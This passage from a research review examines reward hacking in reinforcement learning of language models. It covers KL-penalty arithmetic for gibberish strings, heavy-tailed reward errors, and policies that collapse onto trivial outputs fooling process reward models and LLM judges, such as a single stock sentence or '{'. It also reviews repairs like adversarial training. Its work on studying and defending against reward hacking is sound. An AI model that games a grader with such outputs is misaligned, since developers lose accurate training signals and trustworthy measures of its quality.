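For comparison, *ProofVerifier* (2026), which trained language models to check mathematical proofs, used a penalty coefficient λ of 0.05. At that value, the gibberish's higher score would raise its log-probability relative to the fluent answer by 526 nats, far less than the 9,740 needed to make the two equally probable. The gibberish would still be about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ times less probable. Zhang and colleagues avoided this obstacle by setting the penalty to zero and remapping the tokens, so their results don't show that an ordinary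 training run would reach the same strings.

λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. Doubling every score would double the threshold too. Group relative policy optimisation divides scores by their standard deviation within a group, so a coefficient of 0.05 acts roughly like a λ of 0.05 times that standard deviation.

### Short and repetitive strings cost less

Comparing two individual responses can be misleading, because a prompt has a vast number of fluent answers. Any one 500-token answer is very improbable, but the fluent answers together have a probability close to 1. To become more probable than all of them combined, an odd string needs a score lead of about λ times its negative log-probability in nats. The table assumes that λ is 0.05 and that all fluent answers have the same score.

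| Odd string | Total cost in nats | Score lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens at 5 nats | 10,240 | 512 |
| 2,048 tokens at 0.5 nats | 1,024 | 51 |
| Kwa and colleagues' 133 tokens | 1,340 | 67 |
| 19 tokens at 10 nats | 190 | 9.5 |
| 3 tokens at 10 nats | 30 | 1.5 |

The second row matters because the gibberish Zhang and colleagues found is highly repetitive, and language models predict repeated text easily. If its tokens have an average negative log-probability of only 0.5 nats under the starting model, the gibberish would dominate the trained model's output at any λ below about 0.026, ten times the threshold at 5 nats. The 0.5 figure is a guess, but running the starting model once on each published string would measure the actual value.

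The string that Kwa and colleagues found would need to score 67 points above the average response, but it scored only 1.9 above. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the starting model and gain less than 0.03 points. Very short strings need to score only slightly above the average, so a KL penalty gives little protection against them.

### Rare responses with extreme scores

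A policy can occasionally produce an improbable response even when its KL divergence from the starting model is small. Kwa and colleagues found that whether such responses can substantially raise the policy's average score depends on how quickly high scores become rare among the starting model's responses.

If the chance of a score above t falls as 1/t³, a score above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead writes responses scoring above a million, once in every 100,000 answers, gains the same 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, such as this one, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.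 If errors in the reward model produce the extreme scores, the policy's true quality may not improve at all.

If the chance of a score above t falls as e^(−t) instead, both strategies require about 10 nats. With this light tail, aiming for rarer responses no longer reduces the nats needed for the gain. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. But they doubt that errors in real reward models are independent of quality.

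To test whether the tail is light or heavy, Kwa and colleagues had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 responses and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests a light tail. But 16,000 samples provide little information about one-in-a-billion events, and Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out a heavy tail that their search missed. The long upper tail in the exhaustive one-token search doesn't settle the question, because that search counted every token equally, while the theorem weights each response by how likely the starting model is to write it.

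### Policies trained on process reward scores

Tiwari and colleagues trained one policy on each of two process reward models they had tested with their string search, Skywork 1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and used group relative policy optimisation on AIME 2024 problems, with the process reward score as the only reward. They also tracked how many answers were right. The paper doesn't give a KL coefficient, so its results can't be compared with the thresholds above.

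With Skywork 1.5B, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the team had GPT-4o reword the policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
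| Trained policy | 0.641 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43%, which the team attributes to style. In their other tests, rewording ordinary solutions lowered Skywork scores by only about 0.02 on average, so rewording alone doesn't explain the drop. The remaining 57% survived rewording, but since accuracy stayed near zero, much of it may come from other features that raise the score without improving the mathematics, such as how a solution is laid out. The 43% is therefore probably an underestimate of how much of the gain is exploitation.

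The string search had failed to raise the Qwen model's scores, but in training the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The sentence is relatively probable because chat models often begin answers that way. Suppose the starting model opens with it in one of every 100 answers, and ends the answer there in one of every 10,000 of those cases. The complete response then has a probability of one in a million, a surprisal of 13.8 nats. If ordinary answers scored 0.3, this response would score 0.7 higher and would dominate the trained model's output at any λ below about 0.05.

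### Collapse in other training runs

Similar collapses have happened when a language model acts as the grader and accepts or rejects each answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. After training on 30,000 questions, the policy gave generic replies without content to 5,000 others. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study they surveyed, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs.

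*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) is the strongest evidence that training can also lead to long gibberish. It used a small language model, fine-tuned for the task, to check math answers. The researchers compared this checker's verdicts with GPT-4o's on 1,000 training questions for each saved copy of the policy. The policy learned to fool the checker with a single character, such as "{", or with long meaningless text, and training then collapsed. Training did not collapse when the same checker was used without fine-tuning.

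The single character fits the calculation above, but the long text seems not to. This may be because the checker accepted many kinds of meaningless text. The policy would then have needed to produce only one of them, which is far more likely than producing a particular string. Zhang and colleagues' reward models scored random tokens low, so the policy would have to produce a much rarer pattern to exploit them.

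*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted flaws in a grader to see which ones a policy would exploit. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the grader wrongly accepted answers containing "python". A flaw that rewarded the opening word "Certainly" held accuracy at 64.3%, and the policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much advantage a trigger gave and how often the policy used it at the start of training. The formula for the optimum likewise depends on a score and a starting probability.

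Training in *ProofVerifier* occasionally collapsed despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. Accuracy dropped suddenly and output length changed sharply, often after the reasoning had become visibly odd. *ProofVerifier* used another language model to judge whether the policy's text was still fluent, which can catch odd writing that the main reward misses.

### Over-optimisation with ordinary text

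Training can also go wrong while the text is still fluent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used "overoptimization" for the point at which raising a reward model's score starts to harm what the developer wanted. Measuring this with people would take a great many judgments, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimised against those, and tracked the gold score.

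For reinforcement learning, they found that the change in gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the slope is zero. It falls back to zero when d is e times larger than at the peak, or when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times larger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

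Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. For each of 128 prompts, they generated 8,192 responses with a language model. They then used best-of-N selection, which keeps the response that the trained reward model scores highest out of N, and looked for the N that gave the highest gold score.

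The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992. Aouad and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the gain can't grow faster than the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or the KL divergence. They advise letting the permitted KL divergence grow with log M, because going further risks over-optimisation.

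Choosing the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. With the same 8 nats, a policy could write the 10,240-nat gibberish about once in 1,300 answers, which would raise its average score by 0.02 points. Selecting among ordinary responses raises the score far more for the same small divergence, so a policy that stays close to its starting model is much more likely to exploit the reward model's errors on fluent text than to write long gibberish.

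### Adversarial training with readable responses

Adversarial training looks for inputs that fool a model and adds them to its training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, applied it to reward models with a method called Adv-RM:

1. Train a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores above the starting model's average, while a second reward model scores them as low as possible.
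2. Keep the responses on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each one, as the rejected response, with an ordinary response that scores above average.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and repeat.

The method needs no new human labels because it treats strong disagreement as a sign of poor quality. In a test with a gold reward model, disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality for the adversarial responses but only −0.05 for ordinary ones, so it is a useful signal only when it is large.

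Bukharin and colleagues also trained policies on the target reward model's score alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. We can then compare the flaws that exist with the flaws that ordinary training finds. The table gives the share of 50 pairs in which the reward model preferred the policy's response and human judges preferred the alternative.

| Reward model | Ordinary training | Adv-RM |
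|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 18% | 79% |

Over-optimised policies often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM found that the Skywork model gives high scores to responses that just repeat the prompt, and that the 340-billion-parameter model gives high scores to text without punctuation. The 70-billion-parameter model rewarded nonsense in the middle of long answers. So these reward models had serious flaws that policies mostly didn't find in ordinary training, at least in runs of this length. But a policy that began as a chat model could find them without any remapping of tokens once it was rewarded for doing so.

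Adding the adversarial pairs made later training more stable. Policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar to each other.

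Bukharin and colleagues tested each repaired reward model with a fresh search, training a new adversarial policy against it. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. However, they used the same kind of search each time, and it can't find a response that both reward models wrongly score high. They didn't run a token-level search such as GCG, so the repaired reward models might still give high scores to gibberish.

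### Retraining on biases found through explanations

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. They tested an explanation by adding the feature it named to the lower-scoring response, removing it from the higher-scoring one, and checking whether the scores moved as predicted. In one reward model, they found six suspicious preferences this way, including ones for padding, polished wording and repeating details from the user's question.

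To reduce such biases, they added a suspicious feature to the rejected responses in existing preference pairs and trained the reward model further on the altered pairs. They also trained a control on the same amount of unaltered preference data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of responses designed to exploit reward models.

| Reward model | Before | Control | Altered pairs |
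|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

More than half of each improvement also appeared in the control, so that part came from extra training in general. The altered pairs added 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points beyond the control's gains. On JudgeBench, a test of general ability, the retrained models' scores changed by between −1.3 and +1.7 points.

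He and colleagues tested the repaired reward models only on fixed benchmarks. They did not run a new search against the repaired models or train a policy on the models' scores. Their altered responses were also fluent, so there is little reason to expect the retraining to lower the scores of gibberish.

### Repeating the search after a repair

In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers collected short strings that fooled a language-model judge and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. During later policy training, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, and earlier collapses onto such answers did not recur. Searching again still mattered, because the researchers found new strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

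Developers can also keep the flawed grader but substitute a perfect one for some training steps, as *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* did. Doing this every tenth step was enough when the flaw had only stalled progress, but preventing a collapse took a perfect grader every second step. Even then, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. This method suits mathematics, where a program can check the answer, better than open-ended questions, which have no perfect grader.

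Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial training on the gibberish they found to future work. If developers added those strings to the preference data as rejected responses, they could test the new reward model by repeating the search with new random shuffles of the vocabulary. Reusing the old shuffle would lead back to gibberish that the new training data already cover.
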